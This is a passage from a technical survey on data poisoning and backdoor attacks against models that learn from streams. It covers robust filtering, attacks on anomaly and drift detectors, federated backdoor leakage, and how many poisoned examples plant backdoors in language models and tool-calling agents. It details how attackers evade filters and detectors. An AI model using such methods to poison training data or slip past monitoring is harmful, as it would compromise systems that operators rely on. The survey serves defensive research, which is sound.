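Removing outliers is harder, because the usual methods go through the data repeatedly. They find a suspicious direction, remove some examples, recompute the covariance and start again. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this in a single pass when estimating the mean of contaminated data. Earlier efficient methods kept the whole dataset in memory, which limited their use against data poisoning.

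The method of Diakonikolas and colleagues stores the filters instead of the examples. A simple filter rejects any example x for which v·x exceeds a cut-off t, so the defender needs to store only v and t. (The actual method gives suspicious examples less weight instead of rejecting them.) Ordinary filtering can take about d rounds, and storing a d-dimensional vector for each would again require about d² numbers, so they designed a procedure with far fewer rounds. Since the algorithm can't return to old examples, each round applies the stored filters to new ones and uses the result to find the next direction v.

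They proved that the memory required grows only in proportion to d, apart from logarithmic factors. If the clean data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the estimated mean is within a constant multiple of σ√ε of the true one with probability at least 90%. Even with unlimited memory, no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor. *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA (2023)* extends this line of work to finding the direction in which clean data vary most, also with less memory than a full covariance matrix needs.

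Limited memory alone is therefore not the obstacle if the stream is stationary, meaning that its examples keep coming from the same distribution. But an algorithm can estimate the mean accurately without removing the poison. Poison at rate ε moves the mean by ε‖Δ‖. At 5%, any poison within about 4.5σ of the clean mean moves it by less than σ√ε, so an algorithm could leave all of it in place and still meet an error bound of that size. Such poison is harmless if the goal is to estimate the mean, but a model trained on the data could still learn a backdoor from it.

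The guarantee also assumes that every example comes independently from one fixed distribution. The attacker may choose that distribution with full knowledge of the algorithm but can't change it later, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who packs the poison into a few windows. The clean data and the network that produces the representations must also stay the same, but a model that learns from a stream changes with every update.

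The method also needs on the order of d²/ε examples, which is about 5.2 million for 512 dimensions and 5% poison, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The one-pass method that estimates a full covariance matrix, as whitening would require, needs on the order of d⁴/ε², or about 27 trillion. A class that received 5,000 new examples a day would take almost three years to supply even the 5.2 million, and the honest data and the network would both have to stay the same during that time.

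## When poison looks like natural change

The guarantees for one-pass filtering hold only while clean data come from a fixed distribution, and in most streams that distribution changes. Suppose hats for cats become fashionable, and 5% of the images labelled "cat" in a photo stream now include hats. An attacker could create the same 5% by pasting hats onto ordinary cat pictures, so that the model later classifies other things in hats as cats. In either case, a filter would find a small, unusual group.

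### Why no test can separate identical mixtures

The argument against filtering such a stream has three premises:

1. A filter judges new examples by how far they depart from a baseline.
2. Honest data in a stream also depart from the baseline, because they change over time.
3. Some natural change would produce the same mixture of examples as the poison.

If all three hold, no test on the data alone can distinguish the poison from natural change, because the data are the same in both cases. Whether a filter deletes hats or keeps them, it has to treat planted and genuine hats alike.

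The third premise will rarely hold exactly, so it matters how well a test can do when the two mixtures are only similar. Let P be the distribution of a whole window of data after the natural change, and Q its distribution after the poisoning. Any test amounts to a set S of windows that raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(S), the probability of an alarm when the change is natural, and its detection rate is Q(S). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set:

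TV(P, Q) = max over S of |Q(S) − P(S)|.

So for every test,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the examples are independent, the distance δ for a single example bounds the distance for a window. Replacing one example from the naturally changed stream with one from the poisoned stream changes the probability of an alarm by at most δ, so replacing all n examples in a window, one at a time, changes it by at most nδ.

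Suppose the best possible test on a single photograph of a cat in a hat has a gap of only 2 percentage points between its detection and false-alarm rates. Since hats appear in 5% of the images, δ is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. Over a window of 100 images, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. A defender who accepts false alarms in 5% of windows would catch at most 15% of the poisoned windows.

A longer window helps if δ isn't zero. A tighter bound replaces nδ with 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is 9.5 points for 100 images and 63 points for 1,000. These are upper limits, and the best available test may do much worse. If δ is zero, the limit stays at zero however much data the defender stores.

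The bound also covers filters that train a network first, such as the spectral filter and activation clustering, because the network and its representations are computed from the same data, and no further computation can increase the distance between P and Q. But the bound does not establish how often a natural change resembles poison, so the strength of the argument depends on the third premise.

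### Planted hats and natural tennis balls

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing the labels. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to predict "cat" when an image contained a hat.

They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet data classify the picture as "tennis ball". Earlier work had found the same effect with deer antlers in CIFAR-10.

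Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting poison is ill-defined unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples rather than a proof, and the hats are the weaker example. The pasted images were only somewhat realistic, so a good test might detect the pasting, although better editing could hide it. The tennis balls are a stronger example because they belong in their class, and a filter that removed everything an attacker could later exploit would have to remove them too.

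Every existing defence therefore relies on some assumption, stated or not. The spectral filter and activation clustering assume latent separability. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, though it can be as large as a hat, or that poison doesn't help a model classify clean data, which clean-label poison can violate. Still others assume that features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy, but many useful features are rare.

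Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as anything an image either has or lacks, and write g_φ(k) for the model's average margin (its confidence in the given label) on images with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k).

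A backdoor that works must have a strong trigger at some point, because the trigger has no effect when the model trains without poison (k = 0) but controls the model's output once it has trained on all the poison. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to remove the weaker one instead.

To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the images, and measured how including each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly supported one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups (20% in one case).

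The deletions worked against all eight attacks tested. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of test images containing the trigger. After the deletions, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The spectral filter left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or less in three of the four attacks with wrong labels, but did well against some clean-label attacks. An older defence, which assumes that training on poison doesn't improve performance on clean data, did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight attacks and much worse in one.

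The assumption failed at first in an attack with 5% poison. The networks had seen so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved the problem by training on random subsets of 30% of the data instead of 50%, but they found the cause by examining images they knew to be poisoned.

The assumption would also be less reliable in a stream. The paper's example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because one new picture of the breed quickly improves accuracy on it. New features of this kind keep arriving in a stream, and a method that deletes the strongest feature could delete them first. Training 100,000 networks for every window is also infeasible.

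### Information beyond the examples

A defender can get around the bound by using information beyond the examples. P and Q then become distributions over both the examples and that information, which can increase the distance between them.

Labels can help distinguish poison from natural change. If a camera develops a fault, more pictures of planes may contain a grey pixel, but honest annotators wouldn't all start calling those planes birds. Clean-label poison is correctly labelled, so a filter can't use wrong labels as evidence of it.

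Knowing the source of each example can help more. A real fashion for hats should reach many unrelated contributors, while planted hats come only from accounts that the attacker controls. A small set of recent pictures from trusted photographers would also help tell the two apart. If 5% of cat pictures really show hats, the chance that 100 trusted ones show none is 0.6%. For a feature in 0.1% of pictures, however, that chance is about 90%, and the defender would need about 3,000 trusted pictures to reduce it to 5%. The comparison also assumes that trusted sources follow the same trends as everyone else. An attacker can make these checks less useful by choosing a feature that is already in fashion or by spreading the poison over many accounts.

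Strictly speaking, measuring how the data affects the model usually gives the defender no new information for telling poison from natural change, because the defender trained the model on that same data. The exception is when an attacker adapts the poison to the current model, since a natural change, such as a change in fashion, doesn't depend on the model's parameters. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) makes a similar distinction for attacks on deployed classifiers, and notes that most methods for detecting a change in the data treat the change as independent of the classifier.

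*Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this dependence by comparing the current model's output on an example with that of an earlier copy. The comparison helped distinguish poison even from images of an unfamiliar kind. It would not reveal poison made without using the model, such as pictures of cats with hats pasted on.

### Which clean examples a filter flags

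Even a test that separates poisoned examples from clean ones well can produce mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose a stream contains a million examples, 50 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 95% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 48 poisoned examples and about 10,000 clean ones, so about one in 210 flagged examples is poisoned. At one minute per example, a person would need more than four 40-hour weeks to check them all. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.005%.

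If the defender deleted everything flagged without checking it, the clean data lost would come mostly from groups far from the rest of their class, because such groups get high outlier scores whether an attacker or an honest contributor produced them. Losing 1% of the clean data would matter much less if the losses were random.

New groups are especially likely to be mistaken for poison because they start out small, as poison usually does, and the network hasn't yet learned what they share with the rest of their class. The first owls in a stream of songbirds, unlike the merged pets and digits, would reach the filter before the network had trained on them.

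The average false-alarm rate can hide this. Suppose a new group makes up 5,000 of the million examples, and the filter flags all of them along with about 5,000 others. The overall rate is still 1%, but the model learns nothing about the new group. If the filter keeps deleting the group, the model never learns to represent it as part of the class, so the group continues to look unusual. Khaddaj and colleagues make the more general point that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few examples, which suggests that such losses would matter.

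### Frozen and updated baselines

In the simplest design, the defender estimates a baseline from trusted data and never changes it. This prevents an attacker from shifting the baseline, but the filter rejects more honest data as those data drift. Suppose a filter computes one number for each example and rejects any example more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. If the numbers for honest data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the filter at first rejects 0.27% of honest examples. If their mean then drifts by 0.05 a day, the filter rejects 2.3% after 20 days and half after 60.

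Updating the baseline avoids this, but the defender must decide which new data to include. One policy is to include only data that raised no alarm, which should keep out sudden changes. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tests this policy on a detector that predicts sensor readings, such as the water level in a tank, and raises an alarm when its predictions stay wrong for a whole sequence. The policy makes poisoning harder because the poison must avoid raising an alarm, but the attack still trained the detector to accept particular false readings without much effect on the rest of the system.

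In an earlier study, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) examined a detector for networks that carry internet traffic between cities. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It treats the first four directions as normal traffic and raises an alarm when too much of a measurement lies outside them. The spectral filter uses the same mathematics but treats the direction of greatest variance as suspicious.

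The attacker planned a denial-of-service attack that would flood one route through the network, and prepared for it by adding irregular extra traffic to that route. This increased the variance along the route, so PCA came to treat large swings there as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues tested the attack on measurements from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed about 8% after a week in which the attacker added 4% to the traffic on the route's links, and 24% after a week in which the attacker added 10%.

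The attack was more effective when spread over several weeks. The detector was retrained each week on the previous week's data, excluding measurements that had raised an alarm. An attacker who increased the traffic by 5% a week could hide half of the floods after three weeks. Each week's poison looked only slightly unusual compared with the week before, which already contained some poison. A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, reports that spreading the attack out greatly reduces the extra traffic required and makes the attack only moderately longer.

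The researchers ran these multi-week tests on simulated traffic with no long-term change. The real traffic varied so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. They also tried a detector that measures spread with medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. After ten weeks of poison growing by 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods, while the original missed more than half. So a better estimator can slow gradual poisoning considerably, at least when legitimate traffic doesn't change over time.

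### How forgetting old data helps the attacker

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much poison an attacker needs to move a baseline. Their detector stores the mean c of past data and accepts a new example x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r,

where r is a fixed radius. It then includes each accepted example in the mean. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious example that lies outside this sphere. The most effective poison sits right at the edge of the sphere, in the direction of that example. The detector accepts it, the mean moves slightly towards it, and the attacker places the next one at the new edge.

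If the detector started with n examples and never forgets any, each new one counts for less than the last. After i poisoned examples, the mean has moved by a distance D, measured in radii, of at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) examples, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead keeps a window of constant size n, every poisoned example moves the mean by r/n, and

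D = i/n.

The table shows the number of poisoned examples required when n is 1,000 and the attacker supplies all the new data.

| Distance to move the mean | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps a window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

The attacker's effort grows in proportion to the distance whether the detector drops its oldest example, a random one, or an average one. In simulations with 100 stored examples, the same was true when the detector dropped the stored example most similar to the new one, and in high dimensions this rule was even less secure than dropping an average example. Kloft and Laskov had expected it to give more protection because it keeps the stored data varied.

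If a detector never discards old data, those data slow the mean's response to natural change as well as to poisoning. The baseline gradually becomes fixed, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

The difference between the two kinds of memory also matters less in practice than the formulas suggest. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) tested the theory on requests to a real web server and 20 known exploits. The mean had to move by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii before the detector accepted the malicious requests, and over such short distances the exponential curve is almost a straight line. The attacker never had to replace more than 35% of the stored data, even with approximations that roughly halved the speed of the attack.

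Limiting the attacker's share of the new data protects the baseline better. Suppose that each new example is poisoned with probability ν. A poisoned example pushes the mean outwards by 1/n of a radius, while an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so on average the mean never moves further than

D = ν/(1 − ν),

however long the attack continues. With a 5% share, the limit is about 0.05 radii. Depending on the method of breaking in, the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of the method that needed the largest share, the attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%, close to the predicted limit.

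This guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the detector accepts all honest examples. If the attacker moves the sphere far enough that it rejects some of them, those examples no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov address this by returning the detector to a safe earlier state whenever the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. If 5% of the examples are poison and the limit is 1%, the mean can then move by at most about 0.063 radii on average.

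The other condition is that the honest data keep the same mean. If they drift, the pull is no longer towards the original baseline. Natural drift can also push the false-alarm rate over the limit, which would return the detector to an outdated baseline when it needs a new one. The protection is therefore strongest in a stream that hardly changes, where a frozen baseline would work almost as well.

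As with robust estimates of the mean, protecting the baseline may not protect the model that trains on the stream. Poison that already lies inside the sphere can enter the training data without first moving the mean.

### Drift detectors under attack

Operators of changing streams often use a drift detector, a program that raises an alarm when the distribution of the data changes. The alarm may prompt them to retrain the model or look for the cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause is natural. An attacker also doesn't have to avoid setting it off. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poison that delays a model's adaptation to real changes and poison that makes it adapt too much. If the operator can afford to label only some of the data, fake drift from an attacker may also use up those labels.

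The number of alarms is a poor measure of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested detectors for networks of connected devices, using training data with flipped labels or added noise. EDDM, which monitors the distance between a classifier's errors, raised more alarms than two other common detectors. But the number of alarms varied widely with the classifier, the kind of attack and the amount of poison, so an operator couldn't use one alarm threshold for every system.

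Drift detectors can miss some changes even with unlimited data. Most of them compare a recent window with a reference window, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows exactly which changes this comparison misses. Suppose a detector compares the latest 100 examples with the 100 before them, and the first 20 of every 100 examples in the stream are poisoned. Any 100 consecutive examples contain exactly 20 poisoned ones, so the two windows always contain the same mixture. The detector raises no alarm, although the poison rate keeps jumping between 0% and 100%.

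The result depends on the reference window:

- With two adjacent sliding windows of length l, the detector misses any pattern that repeats every l examples.
- With a fixed reference window, it misses such a pattern only if the pattern's average also matches the reference.
- With a growing reference window, it misses only changes that are over before monitoring begins.

In simulated streams of 1,000 examples, detectors almost always missed the changes that the theory predicted they would miss. But the attacker needs accurate knowledge of the detector. Lengthening a fixed reference window from 100 to 150 examples exposed a repeating pattern that the detector had missed. Running detectors with different windows would leave an attacker with fewer patterns to use.

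Under the theorem, a repeating pattern avoids detection only if it was there from the start, because the detector can pick up the change when it begins. If a fixed reference window contains no poison, the detector can miss later poison only if its average rate is also zero. With enough data, a defender with a clean reference can therefore detect that something has changed, but telling whether the change is an attack is still harder.

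Hinder and colleagues also use the blind spots to help the defender. Water companies can detect leaks from changes in pressure, but pressure also varies with daily and weekly demand. A detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored them and mainly flagged the leak. This works only for natural changes the defender can predict, and it would also hide any poison that followed the same weekly pattern.

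In malware detection, the drift detector sometimes also selects the training data. Because new malware often looks unlike old malware, some defenders send the most unusual files to an analyst and then retrain on them. This gives an attacker a reason to make poison look unusual, the opposite of the incentive under the industrial policy of retraining only on data that raised no alarm. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested a backdoor against such a system. The attacker added a trigger to harmless files, which kept their correct labels, and the defender retrained on the most unusual of them. The attack succeeded if the system classified malware with the trigger as harmless and didn't rank it among the 500 most unusual files in a later month.

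In one dataset with more than 22,000 original training files, adding 100 poisoned files was enough to make the classifier label 87% to 100% of the malware with the trigger as harmless, depending on the trigger's design. Fooling the drift detector as well was harder, and adding more poisoned files sometimes made the combined attack less successful.

Yang and colleagues trace this to how one kind of drift detector works. It compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it must be able to reconstruct the file, and treats files far from the centre of the harmless group as unusual. When it had many poisoned files to tell apart, it ran out of room near the centre and moved files with the trigger outwards. In one test, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance between the centre and malware with the trigger. With a larger detector, which had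 more room, the distance fell slightly instead.

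## How missed poison builds up over many updates

Most tests of a filter measure how much poison it removes from one dataset or batch. In a stream, new poison keeps arriving, and the model keeps what it learned from examples that got through earlier. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, for instance, the filter removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but the experiment covered only one round of poisoning. If an attacker sent such files every week, 4.4% of them would get through each time.

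A few missed examples often do no harm in a fixed dataset, because the defender trains a new network after filtering and too little poison remains to teach it the backdoor. A model that learns from a stream keeps what it learned from earlier batches, so the poisoned images missed in each batch add to those missed before.

### Backdoor leakage in federated learning

Wang, Hayase and colleagues call this problem backdoor leakage, in which a model slowly learns a backdoor from the poison that a filter misses in each round. They demonstrated it in federated learning with handwritten digits from the EMNIST dataset. In every round, the server picked 50 devices, each holding 100 images. On average, 3% of the devices were dishonest, or one or two per round. Each dishonest device held ten images of a 7 with a small black square in the corner, all labelled "1".

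The experiment ran for 12,000 rounds, so the server received about 600,000 updates, about 18,000 of them from dishonest devices. Even a defence that stopped 99% of those 18,000 updates would have let about 180 through.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues compared eight existing defences. One version of SPECTRE scored the devices by their gradients, and another scored them by their average representations. Some of the other defences limited the length of each update, added random noise, discarded updates far from the rest, or replaced the average update with a kind of median. The attack success rate eventually approached 100% under all eight, and it rose most slowly under SPECTRE. In equally long runs on harder datasets, the rate reached about 100% on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100, and 70% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

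The original spectral filter and activation clustering were not among the eight, so the evidence about them is indirect. SPECTRE is the method most similar to them and usually the strongest of the three, so the other two probably would not have lasted longer.

Poison leaked through much faster when more devices were dishonest. With 15% of devices dishonest, the attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time on EMNIST after 1,200 rounds, whichever defence the server used. On CIFAR-10, the representation version of SPECTRE did clearly better, but the attack still succeeded 75.8% of the time, against 87.5% to 93.5% with the other defences.

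The theory also doesn't guarantee that SPECTRE removes all the poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues proved that if the clean and poisoned representations follow bell curves and lie far enough apart, SPECTRE reduces the dishonest share from α to a constant times α³. For a share of 3%, α³ is 0.0027%. The proof also requires on the order of d²/α³ devices per round, where d is the number of dimensions SPECTRE keeps. With the 32 dimensions kept in these experiments, that is about 38 million devices, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but the server picked 50.

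### When the data change as well

The 12,000-round runs used a fixed data distribution, so they show that leakage doesn't depend on distribution shift, but not how the two combine. The fixed setting is also somewhat artificial. An operator whose data never changed could stop training once the model was accurate, and with 3% dishonest devices, the model becomes accurate before it learns the backdoor. Operators keep training because their data change, which gives the missed poison time to accumulate.

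Wang, Hayase and colleagues did test changing data, but in shorter runs and mainly to evaluate their own defence, shadow learning. It trains a second model on filtered data and stops that training early. In these tests, 15% of the devices were dishonest and the data changed every 400 rounds. The first change cut the images of each digit from 2 to 5 from ten per device to one. Shadow learning then classified 99.7% of ordinary images correctly, with an attack success rate of 1.0%. Retraining a model from scratch every 400 rounds, with SPECTRE filtering in every round, gave a much worse combination of accuracy and security.

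In a harder test, the honest devices' supply of images labelled "1" shrank from ten per device to five and then to one, while each dishonest device kept its ten poisoned images. The poison's share of that label rose from 15% to 26% and then to 64%, although the attacker changed nothing. Even with shadow learning, the attack success rate rose to 14.7% and then to 74.6%. Ordinary accuracy stayed above 99%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. Stopping the second model earlier lowered the success rates to 4.2% and 33.8%, but also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

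Wang, Hayase and colleagues note that dishonest devices would rarely keep exactly the same data while everyone else's changed. Still, the test shows that when one kind of honest data naturally declines, a small, steady amount of poison can come to make up most of a class. A filter tuned to the old proportions would then be out of date even if the attacker changed nothing.

### A simple model of the build-up

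The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker sends 100 poisoned examples a day, a filter removes 95% of them, and the model learns the backdoor once it retains the effect of 250. Let m be the number missed each day, here 5, and let f be the share of the accumulated effect that the model forgets each day. The effect after t days, measured in examples, is

Bₜ = (1 − f)Bₜ₋₁ + m.

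Starting from zero, this gives

Bₜ = m(1 − (1 − f)ᵗ)/f.

If the model forgets nothing, Bₜ is mt, so five examples a day reach 250 in 50 days. If it forgets 1% a day, the effect reaches 250 on day 69. If it forgets 5% a day, the effect levels off at 5/0.05 = 100, below the threshold of 250. The table gives the same calculation for other filters.

| Poison removed each day | No forgetting | 1% forgotten daily | 5% forgotten daily |
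|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| 80% | 13 days | 14 days | 20 days |
| 90% | 25 days | 29 days | never |
| 95% | 50 days | 69 days | never |
| 99% | 250 days | never | never |

If the model forgets nothing, a better filter only delays the backdoor. If missed poison adds an effect m each day and the model forgets a fixed fraction f of the accumulated effect each day, the total can never exceed m/f, so a good enough filter prevents the backdoor permanently. The filter must remove at least 97.5% of the poison if the model forgets 1% a day, and at least 87.5% if it forgets 5%.

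This protection depends on how much poison the attacker sends. With 5% daily forgetting and a filter that removes 95% of the poison, an attacker who sent 500 examples a day instead of 100 would succeed in 14 days. But larger amounts of poison are often easier to detect, so the filter might remove more than 95%.

The accumulation model's simplifications could make it too pessimistic. It counts every missed example equally, but the examples that pass a filter may be the ones in which the trigger has the least effect. The filter may also improve as the model being trained learns the trigger and represents poisoned examples more distinctly. But missed poison can also make the filter worse by gradually shifting the baseline it relies on.

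### How many examples a backdoor needs

Some evidence supports the idea of a threshold. In the language models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, the threshold lay between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small language model fine-tuned to call software tools as an agent. The study's 161 training runs each used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples, and an attack counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time.

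No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and attacks often succeeded from about 1,000. Adding clean data did not protect the model against a given number of poisoned examples, but it helped hide the backdoor, because the model needed enough clean examples to learn to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

If the threshold in the simple model were 750 instead of 250, the attacker would need 150 days without forgetting. With 1% daily forgetting, the effect would level off at 500 and the attack would fail. A defender can't easily calculate when an attack would succeed, because the threshold isn't sharp and varies with the model and the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, success near the threshold depended on the random seed of the training run, and there was no warning sign in the training loss.

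Both studies tested poison mixed into a single training run rather than added in small amounts each day for months. Their results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but they don't show that the effects of widely spaced examples accumulate in full, which depends on how quickly the model forgets.

### How quickly models forget

Backdoors fade when an attack stops. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), a single manipulated update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. The rate then gradually fell as honest devices kept training. Backdoors triggered by common sentences tended to fade faster, perhaps because honest users' data contained the same sentences. Ordinary data poisoning in a single round, without a manipulated update, didn't plant the backdoor.

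*Neurotoxin* (2022) attributes the fading of a backdoor to honest updates that overwrite the weights storing it. An attacker therefore has to keep taking part, even when the server has no defence, and a filter that misses a little poison in every round allows this.

Researchers often describe persistence by a single number. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated backdoors, defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which it works more than 50% of the time. But a backdoor can fall below 50% quickly and then fade very slowly. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), the success rate was at least 50% in no more than ten of the rounds after the attack ended, but at least 40% in 13 to 27 rounds, 30% in 110 to 170, and 25% in 272 to 387.

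Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor using three ways of mixing the poison into the training data, and all three produced success rates near 100%. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoors faded differently. One dropped faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers don't draw a general rule from only three cases.

Assuming a constant daily rate of forgetting is therefore too simple. If part of what a model learns fades within days and the rest lasts for months, the lasting part would build up almost as it does in the column without forgetting. An operator who measured forgetting only during the first few rounds after an attack would overestimate how much it protects the model.

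### Small pushes in the same direction

Some kinds of poison would not build up even if a model never forgot anything. Suppose a learner estimates a number by averaging the results of many tasks, and an attacker raises the result of every tenth task by 1. The average is too high by 0.1 after 100 tasks and by the same amount after a million. If the attacker poisons only ten tasks, the error shrinks from 0.1 after 100 tasks to 0.001 after 10,000. If the attacker poisons every tenth task but raises or lowers the result at random, the errors mostly cancel and their effect on the average also shrinks towards zero.

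Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved results with the same pattern for a model that learns tasks one after another. At each step the learner minimises its loss on the current task plus a penalty for moving away from the previous model:

wₜ = argmin over w of { L(w; Dₜ) + ½‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²_H }.

Here wₜ is the model after task t, Dₜ is the data for that task, and the matrix H sets how strongly the penalty holds back each part of the model. The attacker may poison a fixed number of tasks or a constant share of them, with either random noise or a consistent shift.

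If the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks with a consistent shift, then for some learning problems no choice of H guarantees that the model converges to the right answer, even if the budget for each attack is limited. Intuitively, such a shift looks like a legitimate change in the tasks, so a penalty strong enough to block the poison would also block real learning. A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, or if the poison is limited in size and averages to zero.

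Hu and Duan studied an attacker who sees the current model and data and tries to lower general accuracy, so their theorem doesn't predict when a backdoor will appear. But an ordinary backdoor attack has both dangerous features, because its poison continues as long as the stream does and every poisoned example links the same trigger to the same label.

### Filters as sets of allowed examples

Whether small pushes add up also depends on the directions a filter allows. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analysed this for filters defined by a fixed set of acceptable examples. Their learner is a logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y of +1 and −1. Each accepted example changes the parameters by

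θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηgₜyₜxₜ,

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model is more wrong. Every step is therefore a positive multiple of yx, and the attacker can move the model only along directions that the allowed values of yx can add up to. The attacker wants to reach a particular harmful model θ*, and three cases are possible:

- In the easy regime (easy for the attacker), the allowed set contains small steps pointing straight at θ*. The attacker can reach it quickly.
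- In the hard regime, the allowed values of yx all lie in a convex region that contains no point in the direction from the starting model to θ*. No number of poisoned examples can then produce θ*.
- In the intermediate regime, the set contains some points in the right direction but no small steps. The attack may be fast, slow or impossible, depending on the details.

A filter that limits only the length of x is always in the easy regime, because a ball around the origin contains small steps in every direction. To bring the model within a distance ε of θ*, the attacker needs on the order of

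C log(‖θ*‖/ε)

poisoned examples. The number is logarithmic because each example can remove a roughly constant fraction of the remaining distance. If each one removed 10%, for instance, 44 examples would reduce the distance to a hundredth of its original value, and 88 would reduce it to a ten-thousandth. A tighter limit on length increases the constant C, but it also rejects more clean data.

The strongest filter in the study, Slab, rejects an example that lies too far from its class centre along the line between the two class centres. It computes these centres from clean data that the attacker can't alter. In experiments, Slab stayed in the hard regime even when it was loose enough to accept 70–80% of clean examples.

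Similarly, once the spectral filter has computed the direction v and a cut-off, it accepts the examples that lie between two parallel planes, one on each side of the mean. But it computes v from the suspicious data and recomputes it for each new window, so the theorems about fixed sets don't apply. The theorems also concern linear models and attacks on accuracy, and Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave neural networks and backdoors to later work.

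### When clean data win

A filter can miss some harmful directions and still work if clean examples repair the damage faster than poison causes it. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri illustrate this with two artificial problems in which the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only length.

In the first problem, each input is a single number, 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. Every clean example contains all the information needed to learn the task, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, inputs have 10,000 dimensions and each clean example carries information about only one of them. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. On average, only one in 10,000 clean examples corrects a given dimension. For every 10,000 clean examples, the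 attacker can add 1,000 poisoned ones, each of which may affect every dimension at once.

Experiments on real data followed the same pattern. A fully-online attacker, who can't choose where the poison goes, supplied 10% of each stream. Errors were lowest on a breast-cancer dataset with nine dimensions, where the filters did very well. They were highest on film reviews with 100 dimensions, where an attacker facing a weak filter could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Two image datasets with 784 dimensions fell in between, probably because their images were centred and similar in size. So filters can work well in a stream when the classification problem is easy.

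Errors were usually lowest when the filter accepted 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter settings removed so much clean data that the model learned too slowly to repair the damage.

These results are less reassuring for backdoors. Clean data counteract a poisoned example that lowers accuracy, because the two conflict, but they don't directly counteract a trigger that never appears in them. A model can get better at recognising ordinary birds without learning to ignore a grey pixel. This may be why the backdoors in the leakage experiments grew even on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify.

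### A quiet phase and one damaging update

An attacker can cause backdoor leakage by sending the same kind of poison in every round. An attacker who sees the current model can also tailor each batch of poison to it. Pang and colleagues call their version of this accumulative poisoning. Their poison first makes the model fragile while keeping its accuracy nearly steady, and one further update then ruins that accuracy, without planting a backdoor.

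The mathematics starts from an ordinary training step. Let θ be the current model, S the next batch and V a set of test examples. After a step with learning rate β, the loss on V is approximately

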